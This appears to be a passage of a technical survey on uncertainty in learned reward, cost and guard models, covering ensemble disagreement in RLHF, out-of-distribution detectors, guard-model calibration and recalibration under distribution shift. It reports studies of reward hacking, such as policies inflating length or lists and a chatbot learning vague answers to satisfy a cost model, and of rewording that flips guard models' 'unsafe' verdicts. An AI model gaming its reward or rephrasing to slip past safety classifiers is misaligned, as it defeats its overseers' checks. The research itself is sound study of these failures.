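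When choosing the best of 16 new responses, two reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. As RLHF shifted the policy's outputs, pairs of reward models agreed less and less on how to rank them, especially if they differed in pretraining. But models that shared their pretraining with the one choosing the outputs scored its choices higher than other models did, which suggests that they shared some of its errors.

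Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining also gave better results. In best-of-$n$ sampling for summaries with the largest reward models, a separate, larger reward model preferred the chosen output to the starting model's in the following shares of cases:

| Reward used for choosing | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models differing only in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
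| Five models differing in pretraining | 90% |

Both ensembles in the table average their members' rewards. Subtracting the standard deviation from that average made little difference. Plain averaging was usually the best rule or close to it, although the cautious rules did slightly better on summaries with smaller models. So most of the gain came from averaging out the members' separate errors, and little came from using their disagreement as a warning.

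Some of the evaluation scores were also too high. The larger reward model that produced them had been trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, showed more cases in which further RLHF made the outputs worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes that the ensembles had failed to prevent. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses contained lists. After RLHF, the share was roughly 50%, both for the policy trained against the ensemble and for those trained against three of its members individually. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the source. The labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimisation greatly amplified this preference. Pretraining the ensemble members separately was not enough to prevent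 these changes.

Disagreement between reward models may work best near the decision boundary, where small differences between them change the verdict. Optimisation pushes outputs far from the boundary, into regions where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The models can then agree on a prediction worse than the best their data allow, unlike in Young's theorem about consistent training.

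The third task is the closest to a learned cost function. Its reward model learned from labels on single examples whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, so its scores had a fixed level. Ensembles helped least on this task, and separate pretraining added little. Every member rewarded short summaries with few numbers, which leave less to get wrong. A chatbot trained against a model of harm could similarly learn to give vague answers, which would satisfy the constraint but make the chatbot less useful. It would be dangerous if the chatbot found an equally simple way to hide harm from every cost model.

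### Newer measurements

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of low-rank adapters (small trainable additions to the model's layers), dropout, and a Bayesian final layer. Each method gives every response an interval, which is the predicted reward plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty. A predicted preference counts as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap.

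The main score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises it in wrong ones:

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T} .$$

Here $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are how many of each are confident. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident in 40 of those and in 5 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is 0.34, and 89% of its confident predictions are right. A model with the same accuracy that is confident in every prediction never flags a possible error, yet it scores 0.40. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs, and it sets limits on calibration error before ranking the models. A model with well-calibrated predictions but no uncertainty estimate could still pass these limits.

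No method was best in every setting, and the ranking depended on the training data, the model's size and its initialisation. Initialisation mattered a great deal, and methods that kept the language model frozen did much better if it had already been trained on a large preference dataset. In the two models examined in detail, the expected calibration error was below 10 percentage points for every method, and the error of the interval bounds was below 1 percentage point. A low interval-bound error is easier to achieve because the measure counts only bounds that fall on the wrong side of the observed frequency, so very wide intervals would score well.

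*RewardUQ* tested the methods on a fixed set of comparisons and left out reinforcement learning to evaluate the uncertainty estimates separately from the complications of training. Its results therefore show how the methods behave on new comparisons, but not on outputs that a policy has selected for high reward.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a method for use during training. Their reward model predicts several quantiles of the reward, and held-out data determine how wide an interval between quantiles has to be to contain the true score 90% of the time. Training then gives a response less influence if its interval is wide. The weight is

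$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where the noise variance comes from the width of the interval and the signal variance is what remains of the variation among responses to the same prompt. With a signal variance of 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a noise variance of 16 gets 0.2. If the intervals are all too narrow by half, the true noise variances are 4 and 64, and the weights should be 0.5 and 0.06. This method therefore depends on the scale of the uncertainty as well as the ranking.

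The published experiments test only the ranking. For each method, Pan and colleagues took the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty and measured the mean squared error of the predicted reward, shown in the table.

| Dataset | Random half, no uncertainty estimate | Deep ensemble | Pan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
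| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

The large improvement in predicting harm is promising for learned cost functions, but the comparison does not show how much of it comes from better predictions overall and how much from better identifying which predictions to trust. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, but they report no reinforcement-learning results and list such tests as future work. The method's coverage guarantee requires new responses to resemble the held-out ones, and they warn that severe shift during policy training may make the intervals unreliable.

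Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution at an earlier stage of training can backfire. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model on recorded preferences, each with a different strength of penalty for moving away from its starting point. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models, while checking its accuracy on school mathematics problems. They measured reward hacking by adding up the gap between predicted and true reward whenever the prediction was higher.

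| Penalty in the first stage | Total hacking | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

More conservative training was followed by more hacking and slightly more disagreement among the reward models. The most conservative version's responses were also the closest to the reward models' training data, measured by the similarity of their internal features, so unfamiliar responses alone do not explain the disagreement.

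The evidence for the paradox is weak. Three settings would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The gap was negative for most of training, which is the opposite of hacking by the paper's definition. The setting for the first stage also changed the penalty used in the second, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of earlier caution.

Sahoo and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a stronger penalty makes the model's outputs less varied, but their proof shows the reverse, and the measured variety was nearly the same in all three versions. The study still gives a reason to test the assumption that a cautious start makes later optimisation safe.

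### Why a better policy does not show calibrated uncertainty

A penalty on uncertainty can improve a policy even if the uncertainty estimates don't match the actual errors. Suppose an ensemble correctly predicts a reward of 3 for a plain answer, with a spread of 0.5, and predicts 5 for a padded answer whose true reward is 1, with a spread of 1.5. Subtracting three times the spread gives 1.5 for the plain answer and 0.5 for the padded one, so the better answer ranks higher, as it would with any multiplier above 2. Yet the prediction for the padded answer is off by 4, about 2.7 times its spread, and the prediction for the plain answer has no error despite its spread of 0.5.

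Developers usually choose the multiplier that works best, which hides errors in the scale of the variances. Coste and colleagues reported best-of-$n$ results for $\lambda=0.5$ because it performed best, although many other values also worked well. If all the variances had been ten times smaller, a $\lambda$ of 5 would have produced exactly the same policy. Errors of scale matter more when developers apply a safety limit. An unsafe answer with a true cost of 1, a predicted cost of −2 and a spread of 0.5 passes a limit of zero even after developers add three times the spread to the predicted cost.

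The penalty may also help for a reason unrelated to the reward model's errors. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. They then penalise responses whose features the network reproduces badly, which are probably unusual. The table shows the share of correct answers in best-of-512 sampling on three sets of problems. The small network learned only from the first set's training problems.

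| Rule for choosing the answer | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Subtracting the penalty improved accuracy on all three sets, but on the two less familiar ones, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical answer improved it more. The penalty's success on those two sets shows that typical answers were correct more often than the ones the reward model scored highest, but not that the size of the penalty matched the reward model's error on each answer.

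A correct estimate of uncertainty can make a policy worse if the optimisation method uses it badly. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 answers in which they knew the exact variance of every reward estimate. Ordinary optimisation produced a policy worse than the starting one 16% of the time. Subtracting the true variance from each reward raised this to 29%, because an answer with a noisy estimate is not necessarily bad. When they instead used the variances to limit how far the policy could move towards each answer, the figure fell to 5.5%.

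Their practical version for language models subtracts a weighted average of the rewards for the same prompt from each reward, then divides the result by that reward's variance. They trained policies against an ensemble of 20 reward models and used a separate reward model as the ground truth. The table shows how often the trained policy was worse than its starting point, for the smallest and largest distances they allowed it to move.

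| Method | Pythia-1.4B, smallest to largest distance | Qwen2.5-7B, smallest to largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16% to 38% | 28% to 64% |
| Reward minus 0.1 × variance | 16% to 37% | 27% to 62% |
| Reward divided by variance | 15% to 25% | 7% to 5% |

The same ensemble looks almost useless with one formula and very useful with the other, so the outcome depends on the formula as well as on the quality of the variances. Even the large improvement is not evidence that the variances have the right scale. If every variance were ten times too small, dividing by them would make every reward ten times larger without changing the rewards' relative sizes.

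A smaller spread of outcomes is equally ambiguous. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained 80 ordinary policies and another 80 with the KL penalty multiplied by the reward's variance. The second group's true rewards varied less, but multiplying by the variance also strengthens the penalty wherever the variance is above 1. A stronger penalty keeps policies closer to their common starting point, so they will differ less from one another whether or not the variance is informative.

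A direct test would train a policy against an ensemble, collect the policy's outputs at several stages, and measure how the ensemble's error changes with disagreement among its members. For an ensemble of cost models, the test would compare predictions with the share of responses that people call unsafe. *RewardUQ* has suitable measures but no optimised outputs, while Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues optimised policies but mainly scored the quality of the results. Gleave and Irving's oracle could supply the labels cheaply, although its predictions would become less trustworthy as the policy moved away from the human comparisons used to train the oracle.

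## Detecting unfamiliar inputs as a warning of violations

Developers can also treat disagreement among an ensemble's models only as a sign that an input is unlike the training data, not as an estimate of error, and respond by slowing the robot down or calling a person. An ensemble used this way is one of many methods of out-of-distribution detection, most of which need only a single model. Any of these methods can raise false alarms on unfamiliar inputs that are safe and miss violations on familiar inputs, so its value as a warning depends on how common those cases are.

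### How detectors score an input

A detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using held-out data from the training conditions, for instance so that 5% of familiar inputs cause an alarm. This false alarm rate doesn't determine how many unfamiliar inputs will pass without an alarm.

The simplest score is the model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its most likely class. For a yes-or-no model with a predicted risk of $p$, the confidence is $\max(p,1-p)$, so it contains no information beyond the prediction. On the warehouse robot's collision model, a detector that flags low confidence would flag the blind corner, where the predicted risk is 50%, but not the wet aisle, where the predicted risk is 2% and the confidence is therefore 98%.

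Distance scores use the network's features, the list of numbers $e(x)$ that its last hidden layer computes from an input. The detector stores the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ in the training data, then measures how far a new input is from the nearest average:

$$s(x)=\min_c\,\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(e(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training features vary, so a deviation counts for less in directions where they vary more.

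Ensemble detectors measure how much their members' predictions differ, as the safety filter UNISafe does. Other detectors measure properties of the raw input, such as the brightness of a camera image, without using the model.

### Unfamiliar and unsafe are different properties

Both familiar and unfamiliar inputs are sometimes followed by a safe manoeuvre and sometimes by a violation. The table gives an example of each of the four combinations, with invented counts for 10,000 inputs.

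| | Safe | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | The robot drives down an ordinary dry aisle (9,460) | A worker steps out at a blind corner and the robot hits them (40) |
| Unfamiliar | The robot drives past newly painted shelves (440) | The robot brakes too late on the loading ramp (60) |

Suppose 500 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and 60 of the 100 violations occur on those 500. A detector flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones, whether or not they lead to a violation. It raises 450 alarms on unfamiliar inputs and 475 on familiar ones, or 925 in total. It catches 54 of the 60 violations on unfamiliar inputs and 2 of the 40 on familiar ones. The detector therefore catches 56 of the 100 violations, and about 6% of its alarms are for inputs that lead to a violation.

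The alarms are still informative, because the risk without an alarm is only about 0.5%. But an operator who checks every alarm would find nothing wrong 94% of the time, and 44 violations would happen without an alarm. Even a detector that recognised unfamiliar inputs perfectly would raise 500 alarms, of which 12% would be violations, and would miss all 40 violations on familiar inputs.

If a large shift makes half of the inputs unfamiliar and the risk for each kind of input stays the same, the detector raises 4,750 alarms, of which about 11% are violations. Each alarm is then more likely to be right, but the robot would have to stop for almost half of its manoeuvres.

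Some of the 56 violations may not need a detector, because the collision model already gives them a high risk. An extra warning is most useful where the model's prediction is wrong, so much of the research on detectors is about how well they find these errors.

### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the best-known early comparison of uncertainty methods under shift, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Both accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion grew. Ensembles of ten networks had the lowest calibration errors at the larger distortions, and ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones at medium and strong distortions, so the ensembles'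 advantage did not come from size alone.

Good calibration on ordinary test data did not guarantee good calibration on distorted data. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a network's confidence to fit held-out data, gave low calibration errors on unshifted data, but these rose significantly as the shift increased. Results could be even worse on wholly unfamiliar data, where most methods trained on handwritten digits gave highly confident predictions for images from a dataset without digits.

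These results favour ensembles, but they concern the averaged prediction. Ovadia and colleagues did not test whether the spread among the members identified the images the ensemble got wrong.

### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

Researchers often score detectors by how well they separate one dataset from another. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should instead be scored by how many of the model's errors it catches and how many correct predictions it rejects. One reason is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. As they brightened photographs in steps, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These figures don't show where the images stopped belonging to the original distribution, but each prediction was clearly right or wrong.

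Guérin and colleagues also calculated how many errors a perfect novelty detector would catch. For each test they mixed ordinary test images with images from another source and rejected only the images from the other source. When those images contained only classes the network had never learned, every rejection was correct, because the network could not have been right. Even so, in most of these tests the detector missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on ordinary images. With blurred, brightened or pixelated images, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many correct predictions. Scoring six real detectors on how well they detected errors instead of novelty also changed their ranking.

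Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept that these detectors should measure novelty but argue that the usual scores don't. A classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes, and these may not separate those classes from anything else. In one experiment they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the network had learned nothing that distinguishes dogs from cats.

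Larger models reduce this problem slowly. Li and colleagues measured how well a classifier could separate familiar from unfamiliar images when trained on labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet images, the classifier fell about 5% short of the maximum score on a difficult dataset. Using only the most useful features raised the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best features for detecting one unfamiliar dataset worsened detection of others, and developers rarely know in advance what will be unfamiliar.

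Confidence scores don't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, because a model can assign low confidence to a familiar input or high confidence to an unfamiliar one. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Uncertainty was high for familiar photographs that showed several objects, because more than one label could be right.

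Li and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs remain unfamiliar. They confirmed this for a simple Bayesian classifier on fixed image features, which became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew. The argument assumes that enough familiar data can determine every weight in the model. In Young's stopping-distance example, dry-floor records cannot do this, so adding more of them would not shrink the spread on wet floors.

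The two critiques imply different judgments of an alarm on an ambiguous but familiar input, such as the blind corner. The alarm is a mistake if the monitor is meant to detect novelty, but it may be right if the monitor is meant to detect likely errors. A confidence score can therefore do badly by Li and colleagues' standard and well by Guérin and colleagues'.

A small comparison from November 2026 is consistent with that. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 and tested how well different scores separated its 708 errors from its correct predictions on 10,000 test images. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, confidence scored 0.923 and distance from the average features of the predicted class scored 0.822. Combining distance with confidence and entropy, another measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are, scored 0.881, worse than confidence alone.

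The difference was largest among the predictions that a system would trust most:

| Score | Errors among the most trusted 5,000 images | Errors among the most trusted 9,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 8 | 283 |
| Distance | 48 | 461 |
| Confidence, entropy and distance | 34 | 286 |

The combined score also shows that a more accurate scale does not guarantee better ranking. As an estimate of the chance of error, it had a slightly lower calibration error than a combination of confidence and entropy alone (1.9 against 2.6 percentage points), but it ranked the errors much worse.

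Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* does not test on shifted data, and Gogulapati draws no conclusion about shift. The study covers one training run and one simple measure of distance. McAllister and colleagues did test in a changed environment, a new building, where a rule based only on the unfamiliarity of images prevented few of the crashes.

### A runway detector in fog and noise

An experiment on landing aircraft shows how the comparison changes when the inputs change. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues trained a network to find the runway in simulated camera images in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). They counted a result as wrong if the network missed the runway or marked something else. One monitor measured four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images with extreme values. Another compared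 the network's internal outputs for each detected runway with those for correct detections in training.

Their results give the share of images each monitor rejected and how many of those rejections were justified:

| Images | Network wrong | Image monitor rejects | Wrong among its rejections | Internal monitor rejects | Wrong among its rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 20% | 19% | 21% | 11% | 38% |
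| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 31% | 17% | 36% |
| Thick fog | 29% | 95% | 30% | 17% | 47% |
| Slight noise | 32% | 100% | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 82% | 13% | 36% |

On ordinary images, the image monitor did barely better than rejecting images at random. The internal monitor caught almost as many errors as the image monitor, with fewer than half as many false alarms. In fog and noise, the image monitor rejected nearly everything, which is safe but has much the same effect as switching the system off. With slight noise, two thirds of the results it rejected were correct. Frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate but barely changed the four image properties, so the image monitor rejected no more images than usual.

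The internal monitor's failure was more worrying because, under heavy noise, the images it rejected were less likely to be wrong than the ones it accepted. This is probably because it checks only the runways the network detects, so it has nothing to reject when the network finds none. Any score computed from a model's own outputs, including ensemble disagreement, could likewise fail when the model does. Dario and colleagues suggest filtering with the image monitor first, but conclude that the combined system still rejects too many correct results for safety-critical use.

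### Classifiers that judge text

Companies that run chatbots often use a second model, called a guard model, to decide whether a prompt or a response is unsafe. A guard model is a learned constraint function, and unfamiliar inputs for it include new topics, new wording and the outputs of other chatbots.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., September 2026) compared the calibration of 13 guard models on seven benchmarks held out from the training of its own model, LLaDA-Guard, using the expected calibration error of each model's confidence in its verdicts. It also reports average precision, which measures how well a model ranks unsafe text above safe text, with 100 as a perfect score.

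| Guard model | Average precision | Average calibration error | Range across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 8.8% | 1.9% to 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 9.5% | 2.5% to 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 10.9% | 2.1% to 23.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% | 3.2% to 26.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.3 | 19.8% | 6.4% to 42.4% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 81.4 | 25.8% | 3.3% to 65.4% |

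Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of all 13 models at ranking unsafe content above safe content, but its calibration was only middling. The gap between ranking and calibration was wider for ShieldGemma 2B. Its average precision on one set of chatbot responses was 91, yet it gave most of the unsafe ones a probability below 50%, so it missed them at a 50% threshold. Granite Guardian 2B had its worst result on a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito, where it labelled 72% of the prompts unsafe.

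Every model in the table was several times better calibrated on its best benchmark than on its worst, so calibration on one kind of text is a poor guide to calibration on another. Part of the variation may come from the labels. Each benchmark defines unsafe text differently, and Lek and colleagues converted every benchmark's labels to a single yes-or-no label. The same sentence could then count as a violation in one benchmark but not in another. That would be conditional shift, which no detector could reveal from the text alone.

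LLaDA-Guard's better calibration is probably partly due to its design. Most guard models read the text and predict one word, "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can restore them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. The verdict depends on which assumption explains the text better, so it draws on the whole text instead of a few alarming words. Its average calibration error was still almost nine percentage points.

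Paraphrasing is a nearly pure case of covariate shift because it changes the wording but not the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, rephrased chatbot responses and scored each version with six guard models. One model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 98% chance of being safe, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. At least one paraphrase reversed the verdict for fewer than 1% of the responses that the models had confidently rated safe, compared with 36% to 75% of those they had confidently rated unsafe.

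Rewording could therefore often change a confident "unsafe" verdict to "safe", which is dangerous if the original verdict was right. The test doesn't show how often the original verdicts were right. The rates for unsafe responses may also be based on few examples, and a small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning.

More unusual styles had a larger effect on responses rated safe. When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote the responses as Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama or pirate talk, the share of confident safe verdicts that were reversed rose from 0.25% to 6.5% for the larger Llama Guard and from 0.06% to 19% for the larger Granite Guardian.

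They then trained the models, without labels, to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Calibration error fell by up to 40%, although the training did not aim at calibration. When the common target was the average score, verdicts rarely flipped, but the models drifted towards labelling everything safe and became less accurate. A more cautious target, which leans towards the lower scores in most cases, improved both consistency and accuracy for most models. But on the unusual styles, the two larger models' confident "safe" verdicts flipped more often after this training than before.

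### Drift that leaves confidence high

Some guard models are small classifiers that read a language model's internal representation of a text. If developers update the language model, its representation of the same text changes. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated such a change by adding random noise to the representations of online comments without changing the toxicity classifier. The classifier's score for ranking toxic comments above harmless ones fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, which is chance, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors.

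The classifier computes a weighted sum $w\cdot z+b$ of the representation $z$, and its confidence depends on how far that sum is from zero. Noise can flip the sum's sign without bringing it closer to zero on average. The verdicts then become random while confidence stays high, so an operator tracking average confidence could easily miss the failure.

The noise was much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as 2% of the representation's length, or a rotation of about one degree. But they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 numbers, and together these have a length of

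$$0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx0.6,$$

compared with 1 for the representation itself. That is a rotation of roughly 30 degrees. Another result is hard to explain. They report a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every representation, although this should move all the weighted sums by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged.

Sahoo and colleagues used no real model updates, and they list the size of real drift as unknown. Their study shows that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but not that an ordinary update would cause this. A distance score might well detect a change as large as the one in the study, though they did not test such a score.

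A monitor can also watch the scores of many inputs together. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a study from June 2026, compares a guard model's most recent 100 or 200 scores with an equally large reference set. The monitor computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D=\max_s\big|F_{\text{recent}}(s)-F_{\text{reference}}(s)\big| ,$$

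where $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. It raises an alarm if $D$ is larger than almost any value seen in streams without a shift.

Each test used 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a new kind. Across five kinds of change and four guard models, 86.8% of runs had an alarm after the change and no alarm in a matching stream without the change. The table gives the average number of new prompts before the alarm for the two kinds of change closest to natural drift.

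| Guard model | Paraphrased prompts | Prompts in Singlish, Singapore's colloquial English |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 |

These delays are weak evidence of how quickly the monitor would detect a failing guard model. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the earlier ones harmless, so a guard model that classified every prompt correctly would also have set off the alarm. Leong states that the test measures changes in the distribution of scores, not losses in accuracy. In the samples Leong checked, between a seventh and a third of the rewritten prompts were refusals by the model meant to rewrite them, so the prompts did not differ only in wording.

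A guard model can also fail without changing the distribution of its scores. Suppose half the prompts are harmful and score 0.9, and the other half are harmless and score 0.1. If an update swapped the two scores, every verdict would be wrong but $D$ would stay at zero. Conversely, harmless variety can cause alarms. On a realistic mixture of traffic, false alarms for DeBERTa were 5.4 times as frequent as in the original test, unless Leong reset the threshold on similar traffic. An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but developers need labelled prompts to find out whether the violation rate has changed too and where to set the guard model's threshold.

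## Recalibrating with labels and errors from deployment

The labels developers need after a distribution shift depend on the kind of shift. If the only change is that violations are more common, developers can correct every prediction with one number. If the inputs have changed, they can reweight their old labels. If the same input now carries a different risk, they need new labels or some other observation of the model's errors.

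### Matching the correction to the shift

Let $b_0$ be the violation rate in training and $b_1$ the rate in deployment. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a violation for an input $x$ in training are

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{1-p_0(x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{violation})}{P(x\mid\text{safe})}\times\frac{b_0}{1-b_0}.$$

Label-prior shift changes only the last factor, so the corrected odds are

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{1-p_1(x)}=\frac{p_0(x)}{1-p_0(x)}\times\frac{b_1/(1-b_1)}{b_0/(1-b_0)} .$$

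If violations rise from 20% to 35% of cases, the correction multiplies the odds by $(0.35/0.65)/(0.20/0.80)\approx2.15$. A prediction of 0.30 has odds of 0.43, which become 0.92, so the corrected prediction is 0.48.

Developers can estimate the new violation rate without labels from deployment. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, rely on the fact that a classifier's hit rate and false alarm rate stay the same under label-prior shift. Suppose the collision model flags 80% of violations and 10% of safe manoeuvres. At a violation rate of 20%, it flags 24% of all manoeuvres. If that share rises to 34.5%, the new violation rate must be $(0.345-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)=35\%$. The method works even if the model is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as it flags violations and safe manoeuvres at different rates.

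*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes an older method by Saerens and colleagues that uses the old rate as its first estimate of the new one. The method corrects every prediction for the current estimate, averages the corrected predictions to get the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), this finds the true rate only if the classifier is fully calibrated.

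Both methods assume that any change in the model's outputs comes from a change in how common violations are. If the robot starts working at more blind corners, the model will flag more manoeuvres and its predictions may already be right, in which case the correction would make them too high. On a wet floor that the sensors cannot detect, the model flags as many manoeuvres as before, so neither method detects a change.

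Covariate shift leaves the risk of each input unchanged, but a model may be badly calibrated on inputs that used to be rare. Developers can recalibrate it on their old labelled records by giving each record the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)} .$$

They can estimate this ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no violation labels. Suppose 90% of the old manoeuvres were in familiar aisles and 10% were on loading ramps, while the new work is split evenly between the two. Each aisle record then gets a weight of 0.56 and each ramp record a weight of 5. If the violation rate is 1% in aisles and 20% on ramps, weighting raises the average from 2.9% to 10.5%, the correct rate for the new work.

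Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. By the usual approximation, 1,000 old records in this example carry as much information as 360 records from the new conditions. If ramps had made up only 1% of the old manoeuvres, the 1,000 records would be equivalent to about 40. If the robot had never used a ramp, it would have no ramp records to reweight, and the ratio would be infinite. Reweighting therefore requires overlap, meaning that every input that occurs in the new conditions had some chance of occurring in the old ones.

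Under pure conditional shift, the input distribution does not change, so every importance weight is 1. Detecting a change in risk then requires a label or a measurement, such as the actual braking distance.

### The price of a repair

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such repairs work for a system that acts on a prediction only when a confidence score is high enough. In their shift experiments, a classifier sorted requests to a digital assistant, and at least 90% of the predictions the system acted on had to be correct.

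They first created a label-prior shift by raising to 30% the share of requests that fit none of the assistant's categories. With the old threshold, precision (the share of accepted predictions that were correct) fell to 75.3%. They then created a conditional shift by turning some confident correct predictions into errors.

| Shift | Repair | Precision | Share of requests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
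| Label-prior | Reweighting with the exact ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Label-prior | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Conditional, 5% severity | New labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Conditional, 10% severity | New labels | None accepted | 0% |

Reweighting with exact ratios restored the required precision, but the system declined more than half of the requests. With estimated ratios, it accepted more requests but missed the precision target. At 10% severity, no threshold passed the test even with new labels, probably because the shift alone used up the allowance for errors.

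Passing such a test also takes more labels as the true error rate approaches the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate that a system with a 5% error rate needs 179 labelled accepted cases for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its error rate is below 10%. Showing this for 50 groups at once, such as 50 aisles, takes 450 cases per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

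Small conditional shifts are also hard to notice. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic. Within 2,000 probes it detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% conditional shift, which most likely means that it raised an alarm in 11.3% of runs. If it labelled 5% of those probes, it had about 100 labels, and a shift of this size would add only two or three errors to them, which could easily happen by chance.

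### Conformal prediction

Developers can also leave the model's predictions alone and put a bound on their error. In split conformal prediction, they set aside $N$ labelled cases that played no part in training and compute an error score for each, such as the gap between the predicted and the actual stopping distance. To keep the chance of exceeding the bound at or below $\epsilon$, they use the $k$-th smallest score, where

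$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil .$$

If a new case comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$ scores, so it exceeds the bound with probability at most $\epsilon$. With 99 recorded stops and $\epsilon=5\%$, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 30 centimetres, the robot adds 30 centimetres to every predicted stopping distance. The guarantee holds for any model, but the margin is wide if the model predicts poorly.

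The score can also be the error divided by the ensemble's spread. The bound then multiplies the spread, so the margin is still wider where the members disagree more. This corrects an ensemble whose spread ranks errors well but understates them. It doesn't help in the wet aisle, where a multiplier calibrated on dry floors would be too small.

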